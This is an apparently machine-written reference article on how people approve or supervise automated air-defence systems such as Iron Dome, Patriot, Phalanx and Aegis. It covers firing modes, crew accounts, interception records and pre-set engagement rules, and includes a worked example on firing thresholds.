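# Human supervision of automated air-defence systems

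## What is an automated air-defence system, and what does its supervisor do?

An automated air-defence system is a weapon that uses radar and a computer to find incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets or shells, work out where they are heading, and shoot them down. Armed forces use these systems to protect ships, bases, troops and cities. In all of them, the computer carries out most of the steps from detection to firing. What a person has to do before the weapon fires varies between systems, and sometimes within one system from hour to hour.

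When a rocket flies towards a town, radar detects it, and a computer projects its path, finds that it will land among houses and calculates where an interceptor missile could meet it. In one arrangement, called engagement approval, the result appears on an operator's screen, and the interceptor launches only if the operator authorises the shot. An engagement is one decision to fire at one target, together with the firing that follows. In the other arrangement, called system-level supervision, the interceptor launches without anyone authorising that shot. People decide beforehand which area to protect and what kinds of object to fire at, and they switch the system on. An operator then watches the screen and can stop the system.

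Engagement approval and system-level supervision differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of confusion or lack of time. Under engagement approval, an incoming rocket gets through, whereas under system-level supervision the system launches an interceptor. If the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a rocket, the operator's inaction is harmless under engagement approval but could be fatal under system-level supervision.

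### The main systems

Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets and artillery. It entered service in 2011 and can engage targets up to 70 km away, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Public accounts conflict on whether a person approves each interception.

Patriot is a US Army missile system designed to shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. The Army first fielded it in January 1984. Much of what the public knows about its automation comes from John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He described the experience in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

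Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It links a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and first went to sea in 1983 aboard USS *Ticonderoga*. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun that defends a ship against threats that get past its other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980. The Navy's fact file, *MK 15* (2021), gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

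C-RAM stands for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar defence, the interception of short-range projectiles in flight. It is also the usual name for the land-based version of Phalanx, which the United States first deployed at bases in Iraq in 2005. The land version engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at small boats and other surface craft. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributes the difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing or harming bystanders.

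### From detection to interception

Different as a naval gun and a missile battery look, they share a layout. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, divide them into four parts:

- radars, some of which search for and follow objects while others direct the interception;
- a command module, which processes the radar data, plots possible points of interception and manages the engagement;
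- launchers;
- interceptors, which may be missiles or bullets.

An Iron Dome battery has one radar, one battle management and control unit, and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors.

The sequence begins when the radar sends out radio signals and picks up a reflection. From repeated reflections the computer builds a track, its running record of one object with a position, a speed and an assigned identity. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy, explains that the computers on an Aegis ship merge data from several sensors into a single track file. Operators mostly see tracks, not the objects, so their judgement depends heavily on how good the tracks are.

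The next step is to decide whether the track is a threat, generally from its trajectory and velocity. According to SIPRI, Phalanx checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the defended point, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the defended point at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These checks do not establish what the object is or who sent it. They work because few things other than weapons fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

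Larger systems operate in busier skies and need more than this. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and use them to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile systems also carry IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with faulty equipment. Close-in guns such as Phalanx rarely have IFF.

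The computer ranks multiple threats. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome's computer estimates where each rocket will land, and the system saves interceptors by not firing at rockets expected to fall on open ground. These rankings follow from the engagement settings (zones, target criteria, priorities and firing limits) that people enter before or during operation.

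The system then engages the target. The computer works out when to fire and where the interceptor should meet the target, the launcher fires, and radar or the interceptor's own seeker guides it in. Some systems then check whether the target is destroyed. Rapier, Britain's main air-defence missile when SIPRI wrote, needed only six seconds from detecting a target to launching at it.

People can take part at several points in this sequence. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot decision cycle, in which the radar first detects and classifies the object. The crew then add outside information and context that the radar cannot supply, and apply the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, and on whose authority, force may be used. The decision to fire comes next. An operator can still abort the missile after launch.

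### Approving and supervising

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Other systems offer much the same choice under different names. Bode and Watts call the modes manual and automatic. Most of the literature describes a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", the loop being the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which brought these phrases into the campaign against autonomous weapons, adds "out of the loop" for weapons that select targets and fire without any human input or interaction. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the Pentagon's own categories to these phrases.

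| | Engagement approval | System-level supervision |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The system does not fire | The system fires |
| Patriot's name for the mode | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| Common phrase | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
| Nearest Pentagon category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |

Bode and Watts use "on the loop" for a system that picks the targets itself and then needs a person's approval, which most writers would call "in the loop". They do so because the person only reacts to the machine's choice. They argue that when the system is working at full speed, the approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. They have a point, since an operator with a few seconds and no independent information may add very little judgement by pressing a button. But the two arrangements are still worth distinguishing, because if the operator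 does nothing, a system that needs approval holds its fire and one subject only to a veto fires.

Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop phrases such as "human in the loop" altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he objects that "loop" suggests a person constantly watches over each use of force, which is not true even of many ordinary weapons, such as a guided missile that nobody can recall after launch. His objection is to policy language. The words "approve" and "supervise" avoid the problem when describing what an air-defence crew does.

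Under Hawley's definition of supervisory control, the operator receives information about the system's state from a computer, sets goals, and steps in when performance drifts outside the desired limits, but does not control the system directly. In air defence, the supervisor turns the system on, watches the tracks, compares them with what the crew knows from other sources, and stops an engagement that looks wrong. Several people often share the job. A Patriot battery has its own control station, a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above them grants permission to engage.

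How much a supervisor can do also depends on the design. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement while it runs. Human Rights Watch found that the operator of Mantis, a German gun system for protecting bases, "only has to monitor" the automatic engagement, but could not establish whether the operator could also override it.

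Because one system can run in either mode, "supervised" describes how a weapon is used, not the weapon itself. The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), a research project at the Center for a New American Security, makes the general point that autonomy in this sense concerns a machine's relationship to its human controller rather than its intelligence. Switching Phalanx from direct control to automatic mode, for example, does not make it more intelligent.

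Patriot's history shows that crews can come to use an automatic mode very differently even when the switch for it hasn't changed. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, had found that the computer could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations involving aircraft. Engineers had included the mode because they could adapt it from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles, and because some Cold War emergencies might require it. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war trusting the mode too much and kept relying on it.

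Aegis has a stricter limit on its fully automatic mode, which SIPRI reports is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, although the same ships can also fight offensively. For Patriot and Iron Dome, SIPRI says only that the choice of mode depends on the threat, how close it is and the circumstances.

Sources disagree about which mode is normal for Phalanx. SIPRI assumed that close-in guns, as a last line of defence, run in automatic mode as standard, but warned that there was too little information for detailed comparisons. Horowitz says a person normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. The British government told Parliament in 2014, in an answer quoted by Bode and Watts, that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. These accounts may be compatible, since navies can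 give their crews different orders and "authorising release" might mean only turning on the automatic mode, but this is hard to confirm without seeing the orders.

### Why air defence became automatic, and how far it has spread

Air defence was automated because aircraft became faster and more manoeuvrable between the world wars, which left gunners less time to calculate where to aim. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight, of the Second World War, took over part of this calculation. The gunner still followed the aircraft by hand, and the sight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived. SIPRI considers the first automatic air-defence system to be the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed during the same war.

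Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then cut the time further. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy had concluded by the late 1960s that its ships' reaction time and firepower no longer matched the threat, and the programme it began in response became Aegis. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water. The sinking made navies more worried, and the development of Phalanx followed.

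Ballistic missiles were another reason to automate. Hawley considers the details of engaging one too complex and too rushed for a person to take part directly. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defence can comfortably handle. Operators who must approve every shot may then be overwhelmed, even if they could have judged any one of the targets in time. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such attacks.

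Radars and computers have improved greatly, but in 2017 SIPRI judged that automated air-defence systems still worked on the same principle as the Mark 56. Machine learning has since come into use for sensing. Watermolen describes its use on Aegis to speed up radar processing and pick out possible threats, such as small drones, from background noise.

SIPRI's 2017 survey found automatic air-defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia eight. The count includes semi-automatic systems and records ownership rather than the mode crews select, so it does not measure how many states let these weapons fire without approval of each shot. In 2015, the Project on Ethical Autonomy counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-supervised automatic mode. No public survey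 shows how often their crews turn that mode on.

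## Does a person approve each Iron Dome interception?

A person probably approves each Iron Dome interception, at least in ordinary operation. Officers who have run Iron Dome shifts say they decided on interceptions themselves. The head of Israel's missile defence organisation says that a computer recommends whether to fire and an operator can accept or reject the recommendation. However, some legal scholars write that the system engages rockets without human involvement, and public accounts do not make clear what crews do in the heaviest barrages. A crew may also have only five seconds to approve what the computer has already worked out, so the distinction between human approval and automatic engagement is less sharp in practice.

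### From launch to interception

An Iron Dome crew works in a control trailer. Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* reports that during the war with Iran in June 2025, five soldiers typically shared a shift of about three and a half hours. They were a commanding officer, a technician and the operators, whom the army calls interceptors. Block (2017), in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, lists a slightly different crew of five: a commander, two interception officers, an officer who maintains the overall picture of the battle, and a system officer. That list comes from material by mPrest, the company that developed the control system.

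Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* gives the most detailed public description of the firing sequence. It is an undated trade article that seems to predate the first combat interception in April 2011. The table combines its account with later statements by officers.

| Step | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Starts a track from the radar's reflections | Watches the screen |
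| Trajectory and impact point | Projects the path and estimates where the object will land | Checks that the object behaves like a rocket |
| Ignore or engage | Marks the track red if it threatens a protected area | Judges whether the threat is real, and can overrule the recommendation |
| Launcher and interception point | Compares possible interceptions and proposes one | Can choose another option or a particular launcher |
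| Firing | Asks for permission, then launches | Gives or withholds permission |
| Guidance | Steers the interceptor towards the target | Watches the result |

The impact estimate works because an unguided rocket follows a predictable arc. Moshe Patel, director of the Israel Missile Defense Organization, agreed in a public interview, CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), that weapons that manoeuvre pose a harder problem. A cheap navigation unit can turn a rocket into such a weapon, which makes the computer's prediction of a harmless landing less certain.

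According to Defense Update, the computer evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions for each threatening rocket within a few seconds. It looks for the best combination of interceptor and launcher to destroy the rocket outside the protected area while avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. The system starts firing as soon as the operator approves. The radar guides the interceptor, a missile called Tamir, over a data link until the missile's own radar seeker can take over, and the warhead explodes close to the rocket.

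In Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, a set of interviews published in April 2017, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov described how he decided to fire in an interception over Eilat that February, when he was commanding the shift. Asked whether the system didn't do the work for him, he replied that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". Four targets had appeared on the screen. The radar also picks up birds and clouds, so Kisilov had to make sure that these were rockets, and then that they were heading for Eilat and not part of the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai peninsula. He consulted the technician, who was getting slightly different data, and decided to fire once the technician agreed that the town was in danger. All this took 14 seconds.

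### The conflicting accounts

Other crew members give much the same account as Kisilov. In early 2024 a lieutenant responsible for the Haifa area, whom the army identified only as O, told The Jerusalem Post (*From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*) that he decides for his crew and gives them approval to fire at the target, sometimes with three to five seconds to do it. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today (*Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, undated, 2019 or later) that some situations cannot be left to a machine. According to the article, the final decision always rests with the soldiers, one of whom pushes the firing switch. The article wrongly calls Tamir heat-seeking, but Elisha's account of the job is first-hand.

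The contrary view comes mainly from legal scholars. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, write that systems of this type can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". They give no source for this, and "can" describes what the systems are capable of, not how crews use them. Block writes that the designers gave Iron Dome an automated setting because rockets may arrive in large numbers and without warning, and that the weapon then decides whether to launch.

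The labels in this literature give little help in determining whether a person approves each interception. Block calls Iron Dome "human-in-the-loop" in one place and "human-supervised" in another. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg quote the military lawyer Michael Schmitt as classing it among human-supervised autonomous weapons, then report in a footnote that he puts it "in the loop" because people can override it. The ability to override defines system-level supervision, not engagement approval, so these writers may not have been distinguishing between the two.

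Some statements that seem to conflict describe different parts of the process. The Israeli defence journalist Amir Rapaport wrote in *The Dome vs. the Qassam* (2019) that the "lion's share" of the interception process is automatic. This is true even if a person approves every launch, because detection, prediction, planning and guidance are all automatic.

Patel is the most senior of these witnesses, and his answer is harder to classify than the officers'. In 2023 an interviewer asked him whether Iron Dome simply launches when it sees something coming. Patel said that the engineers originally doubted an operator would have time to intervene, but that Iron Dome does allow it. He said the system recommends whether to shoot, and an operator can insist on launching when the computer predicts only a 50 percent chance of success, or refuse when it predicts certain success. He added that officers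 need enough training to decide very quickly whether to shoot.

Patel said the operator "can intervene", which would fit a system that fires unless somebody stops it, but he also described officers deciding whether to shoot, which sounds more like approval. Knowing what happens if the operator does nothing would settle the question, but he didn't say. He also didn't mention a separate automatic mode in that answer, although SIPRI's remark that Iron Dome's mode depends on the circumstances implies that it has more than one.

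The crew accounts deserve the most weight as evidence of ordinary practice because they come from people who did the job, span at least seven years, and agree with Defense Update's early description of a request for permission. However, the interviews are admiring profiles of young soldiers, who have reason to stress their own part, and the army would be very unlikely to let them explain a classified firing mode to a newspaper.

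An automatic mode would be most useful during heavy barrages. Uzi Rubin, who once ran the organisation Patel now heads, said in Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* that a launcher can fire all 20 of its interceptors in about ten seconds, or one every half-second. Nobody can assess each launch separately at that pace, so either one approval covers many interceptors or the system fires without approval. But Rubin was describing what the launcher can do, and crews may seldom use it that way.

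The largest test came on 7 October 2023. Another lieutenant, N, told The Jerusalem Post that she ran from her room at 6:30 in the morning to take command of her battery's defence and stayed for four hours, while Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets. When she said "it is all automatic in your head", she was describing her own trained reactions. Her account shows that an officer was in command throughout, but not that anyone approved each interceptor.

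### How much does the approval add?

On a Sunday night in March 2018, Iron Dome batteries near Gaza launched interceptors at machine-gun fire. Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise, and the radar had registered the bullets as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim. Gross reports about 20 interceptors in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, while Ahronheim (2018) reports 10 in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*. The launches set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters. Israeli forces then fired tank shells at two Hamas positions, possibly because they thought the gunfire had been aimed at Israel, according to Gross.

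Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said that neither people nor equipment had made an error. Zitun reported in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* that Haimovich said "we had five seconds to decide" and that the track had behaved like a rocket in every respect. Haimovich said he did not care at the time whether it was a mortar shell, a rocket or a bullet. The army had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border.

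If a person did approve those launches, as Haimovich's wording suggests, they caught none of the errors, because the crew had the same false track as the computer and no time to look for better information. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports a smaller incident that November, when a battery at Ashkelon fired an interceptor at gunfire inside Gaza after upgrades had made the system more sensitive. The missile exploded in mid-air once it was clear there was no target.

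These episodes support Bode and Watts's argument that a hurried approval amounts to a veto with a time limit, since the crew would have had the same few seconds and the same screen whether they were approving a launch or vetoing it. The two arrangements produce different results only when the crew don't decide in time, and there are no public figures on how often that happens to Iron Dome crews. Policy also favours firing. An unnecessary interceptor costs about $50,000, while a missed rocket may kill someone, and Haimovich said that his forces take no chances when there is even a slight risk to civilians.

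Still, crews sometimes have information that the computer lacks. Kisilov knew about the fighting in Sinai, which was relevant to the rockets' purpose, and his technician gave him a second view of the data. Elisha gave the example of a child playing in sand outside a city, on ground the computer would classify as empty. This example is less convincing because it isn't obvious how soldiers looking at tracks on a digital map would know the child was there.

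Slower targets can leave a crew time to ask for permission to fire. O said that when an enemy drone came to collect intelligence, he had time to ask a more senior officer before his crew shot it down. A Patriot crew did something similar in July 2014, when an unfamiliar aircraft flew out of Gaza. Lieutenant Ron Shavit told Ynet that he radioed the commander of the air force, received permission and pressed the launch button. He said such a decision takes 10 to 45 seconds. Asking permission matters more for aircraft than for rockets, because an unidentified aircraft could be friendly or civilian, whereas a rocket from Gaza is very unlikely to have anyone aboard.

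Officers in the higher layers of air defence don't always have time to consult a superior either. In March 2017, Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked ordered the launch of an interceptor from Arrow, Israel's defence against long-range ballistic missiles, against a missile from Syria. He said he had nobody to consult because the missile might have landed before he could refer the decision upwards.

### Decisions that stay with people

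People decide what to defend, whatever the firing mode. Zion Shai, a retired colonel who had commanded an Israeli air-defence formation, wrote *קרב ההגנה האקטיבית אתגרי המפקד* ("The active-defence battle: the commander's challenges") for a military journal while Iron Dome was still in development. He wrote that commanders would often have to decide what to leave undefended. He cited a lecture in which Gadi Eisenkot, then head of Israel's Northern Command, said that Iron Dome's main purpose was to protect army bases and headquarters, not civilians.

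Officers have since described the priorities differently, but they agree that priorities are necessary. A senior air-defence officer told Lapidot (2016) that "there's simply no way to intercept everything". Haimovich said in 2017 that in a war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, crowded cities and important assets would be protected before open areas. Rapaport expected air force bases and installations such as the Hadera power station to have priority if Israel had to fight in the north and south at once.

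These choices determine which rockets the computer treats as threats, so they affect more people than any single approval does. The system may not fire at a rocket heading for a low-priority area, even if the radar has tracked it accurately.

Commanders also manage the stock of interceptors. According to Shai, this includes deciding whether to fire more than one at a target and whether to use a lower layer of defence when a higher one could also stop it. Haimovich said that in quiet periods he would intercept objects that he would ignore in wartime, and would send two interceptors at one threat if necessary. A crew in a long barrage has to use interceptors more sparingly, because reloading a launcher takes minutes.

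The choice of which defence layer to use is also partly automatic. Besides Iron Dome, Israel has David's Sling for medium-range rockets and cruise missiles, and Arrow as the layer above it. Each system has its own control centre. Patel said that the centres share one picture of the sky and automatically divide targets among themselves to use the cheapest interceptor that will work. An operator can intervene here too, for example by adding a David's Sling shot when the computer has calculated that Iron Dome is enough.

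Shai also wrote that operators must understand the system and be able to "intervene in its decisions". This implies that the system makes decisions itself and that operators need enough skill to notice a bad one. Patel acknowledged that this is demanding, since most of the officers are not engineers and have only recently finished high school.

### What the interception record counts

Iron Dome has been used in far more engagements than any comparable system. Patel put the total at almost 5,000 successful interceptions in May 2023. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that it had passed 10,000 by April 2026, with a success rate above 90 percent. The newspaper's anniversary article quotes the chairman and chief executive of Rafael, the main manufacturer.

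The percentage covers only the rockets that Iron Dome tries to intercept. In the 2014 Gaza war, armed groups launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells at Israel. CSIS reports that Iron Dome engaged around 800 that threatened populated areas and shot down 735, which is about 90 percent of those engaged but only 16 percent of those launched. Most of the others needed no interceptor, so the higher figure is the fairer measure of the weapon's accuracy.

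However, an interception rate can hide mistakes, depending on which rockets it counts. For the fighting in May 2021, officials gave a 90 percent rate for rockets "selected for interception". This rate would leave out any rocket that the computer or the crew wrongly judged harmless and let through. Rapaport's figures for May 2019 count all rockets that should have been intercepted. Of 690 rockets launched, 35 of these got through, which he equates with a failure rate of 10 percent. That rate implies that roughly 350 rockets were heading for inhabited areas.

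Some critics doubt the official numbers. The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel’s Iron Dome interceptor* cites one American analyst who put the effective rate at 30 to 40 percent and another who put it below 10, partly because videos of interceptions cannot confirm that the rocket's warhead was destroyed. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg consider such criticisms refuted but acknowledge that Israel restricted reporting on where rockets landed and that both sides had reasons to distort the figures.

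Casualty figures tend to support the official account. Ynet reports one death in Israel for every 110 rockets in the 2008–09 Gaza war, before Iron Dome, and one for every 750 in 2014. Sirens, shelters and differences between the rockets may explain part of the drop, but a system that stopped fewer than one in ten threatening rockets could hardly have contributed much.

None of these figures measures how well the crew supervises the system. A needless launch at machine-gun fire doesn't count as a failure to stop a rocket, and the interception rate would be the same whether the crew considered each shot or approved it by reflex. A better measure would be how often operators overrule the computer and how often they are right to do so. None of the accounts discussed here includes such figures from Israel.

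### The wars with Iran, and Iron Beam

In the 2026 war, Arrow was the main defence against Iran's ballistic missiles. Iron Dome stopped large falling fragments and, in the north, dealt with missiles and drones from Hezbollah, as Hilla Haddad Chmelnik, a former member of its development team, told The Jerusalem Post. In interviews about that war and the one in June 2025, air-defence soldiers said more about how the army prepared and adjusted the systems than about who approved each shot. Major L., a battery commander, had trained her soldiers in simulators for an Iranian attack. In June 2025 she assigned them to shifts according to whether she expected drones or rockets.

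By 2026 the adjustments had become much quicker. Colonel L., chief of staff of Israel's air-defence systems, described the process to The Jerusalem Post after missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad in March, injuring more than 100 people. At any moment, 25 engineers in an air force bunker were analysing each volley, including the successful interceptions. An investigation that had taken days in the June 2025 war now took minutes. His colleague Major A. said the aim was to influence how the defence handled the next volley.

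The work in the bunker is a form of system-level supervision, even if a soldier in the trailer still approves every launch. The engineers cannot control an interceptor already in flight, but they can find a fault that would otherwise recur in dozens of engagements. Writing for CEPA, a policy research centre, in 2021, Joanna van der Merwe argued that updates to Iron Dome came too slowly at the height of a battle, which gave attackers a chance to exploit its fixed rules. Colonel L.'s account suggests that the army has reduced this delay, although a fault found within minutes may take longer to fix. In CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), Patel likewise advises other armed forces to study even successful interceptions and adapt quickly. In Ynet's *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, a battery commander said that the versions of Iron Dome in service had already changed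 since the June 2025 war.

Iron Beam, a laser weapon, has since joined these layers. Steinwehr (2021, updated June 2025) wrote in *How Israel's Iron Dome and Iron Beam defense systems work* that Israel might soon begin deploying a new system, and by April 2026 The Jerusalem Post listed the laser among the country's defences. The evidence about Iron Dome's crews doesn't show who approves a laser engagement. Because the laser uses no interceptors, a commander has less reason to ignore a rocket to save ammunition. But the laser has to hold its beam on one target before moving to the next, so in a large barrage a person or a preset rule must still determine which rockets to engage first.

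## What do people decide before an attack begins?

When an air-defence system fires without approval of each shot, it follows engagement settings that people chose minutes, months or years earlier. People decide what to defend, where the system may fire, which tracks count as hostile, how many interceptors to use on each one and who may switch on the automatic mode. Some of these decisions reach the crew as orders, while others go into the computer as numbers and zones. The orders and the settings have to match, because an order not to fire over an airport does not restrain a system in automatic mode until somebody enters that zone into the computer.

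### What to defend and what counts as a threat

Under the US Army's manual on air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), planners start with a list of everything commanders would like to protect. They rank each place by how much the campaign depends on it, how badly an attack would damage it and how likely an attack is. They then make a shorter list of the places that the available forces can defend. The commander also sets a level of protection for each place. Against ballistic missiles, level 0 means no active defence, and level 4 means two layers of interceptors that should stop nearly every missile. The ranking changes during a campaign. For example, a port that is vital when troops first land matters less once other ports are open.

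One officer, the area air defence commander, usually controls all defensive fire in a theatre of war, although Army batteries remain under Army command. Orders for the theatre set air routes and open or close missile engagement zones, the areas where missile units do the firing. Routes and zones protect aircraft flying where planners expect them, but give much less protection to a damaged aircraft flying home off its route, so crews also need rules for identifying tracks.

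Somebody has to decide in advance how to treat an aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query. US forces do this partly through a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is therefore in much more danger under "free" than under "tight".

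The rule can also change when time is short. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors their IFF equipment might well be faulty. The same manual told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

Aegis crews can give much of this work to the computer by activating doctrine, the Navy's word for pre-written instructions on how the computer should handle particular kinds of track. One type of doctrine sends IFF queries to aircraft in a chosen area. Another labels each track friendly, unknown or hostile according to its location, speed, course and IFF reply. A third removes tracks from the operators' display if they look false, as tracks caused by weather often do. This last type directly affects supervision because operators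 cannot question the tracks it removes, which could include a real missile if the criteria are too broad.

Speed limits involve a similar compromise. Raising the lower of Phalanx's two limits would make the gun less likely to fire at a helicopter or light aircraft, but would also prevent it from firing at slow drones. No limit avoids both problems, because some drones fly at the same speed as light aircraft.

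People also decide in advance how the system ranks its targets. If the computer ranks rockets only by time of arrival, one that will hit a car park in ten seconds comes before one that will hit a hospital in fifteen. The rocket heading for the hospital comes first only if someone has already given the hospital a higher priority.

### How many shots to fire at each target

The U.S. Army manual describes several methods of fire. In a salvo, the unit fires two or more interceptors at one target at nearly the same time. In "shoot-look-shoot", it fires once, checks the result and fires again only if the target survived. A unit can also fire at set intervals. For example, it may fire once while a ballistic missile is high and steady, and again when the missile is lower and has probably finished any manoeuvre. In a very heavy attack, the unit may fire once at each target and move to the next without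 checking.

Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 80 percent of the time. A salvo of two fails only if both miss, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Shoot-look-shoot fails just as rarely but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of two, because the crew fires the second only when the first misses, one time in five. It requires enough time for that second shot. The 4 percent figure holds only if the misses are independent, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the next.

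The choice of how to fire interceptors matters most when stocks are low. A 2026 article from CIMSEC, a forum for naval analysts, argues that US and allied ships facing large Chinese missile attacks would probably run out of interceptors sooner because of the way they fire them. It adds that a missile fired in defence is no longer available for attack.

### A worked example: lowering the firing threshold

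The numbers in this example are invented. Three rockets are in the air, and the computer estimates that their chances of landing in a defended area are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. The firing threshold is the chance above which the system fires at a rocket. At a threshold of 0.5, the system fires only at the first rocket. If a commander lowers the threshold to 0.2, the system also fires at the second.

If interceptors never miss, an average of 0.35 rockets from this volley hit the defended area at the higher threshold (0.3 + 0.05), compared with 0.05 at the lower one. The extra interceptor prevents an average of 0.3 hits, but it has a 70 percent chance of destroying a rocket that would have landed harmlessly.

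An operator who approves each shot could also choose to engage the second rocket, but that choice would affect only one rocket, while the new threshold applies to every later rocket until somebody changes it. Suppose the same three rockets arrive repeatedly, and the launcher has 20 interceptors and no chance to reload.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors used per volley | 1 | 2 |
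| Volleys until the launcher is empty | 20 | 10 |
| Average hits over 10 volleys | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average hits over 20 volleys | 7 | 13 |

Once the launcher is empty, an average of 1.25 rockets from each volley hit the defended area. The lower threshold therefore gives better protection in attacks of up to 13 volleys and worse protection in longer ones. When choosing the threshold, the commander doesn't know how long the attack will last. A supervisor could raise it as the stock falls, but only if somebody is watching the stock and has the authority and time to make the change.

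A threshold also cannot correct a bad estimate. If the third rocket carries a guidance unit and is about to turn towards a school, the system does not fire at it at either setting, because the computer still estimates a 0.05 chance of it landing there. The opposite error occurred in March 2018, when Iron Dome batteries launched interceptors at machine-gun fire.

An enemy can also exploit a fixed setting. Attackers who worked out the threshold could use up the defender's interceptors by firing cheap rockets that only just exceed it. Scharre (2018) argues more generally in *Army of None* that once an enemy finds a weakness in an automated system, it can keep using that weakness until a person notices and changes something.

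### How Aegis crews write their own rules

Scharre, who had a leading role in shaping Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. He gives an unusually detailed account of how a crew prepares an automatic mode.

A computer called Command and Decision governs the ship's radar and weapons by following doctrine statements. For firing, the crew can choose between four settings:

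- Manual: sailors carry out each engagement themselves.
- Semi-Auto: the computer does part of the work of preparing the shot, and an operator decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM (for Standard Missile): the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before the missile launches.
- Auto-Special: the computer fires at any track that meets the criteria unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode. The crew can use different settings for different threats at the same time. For example, a captain could require approval for every shot at an aircraft but let the system fire on its own at cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

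Preparation starts months before a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the ship's likely missions and the intelligence on the region, then recommends doctrine statements to the captain for approval. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf may need different statements from one in the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. The crew then group the statements into packages, some for times when operators can consider each track carefully and others for a saturation attack. The captain can have a whole package activated with one button. Galluch said that crews test how the statements overlap, because two sensible instructions could together produce an unexpected result.

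When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activate the doctrine with the weapons disabled and check whether any local traffic would have caused the system to fire. The Fire Inhibit Switch makes this safe. Whatever the software does, no voltage can reach the missiles unless somebody inserts a key and turns it until a light goes green. But these tests cover only peacetime traffic, and Scharre points out that a war will bring combinations of aircraft and ships that the crew haven't seen.

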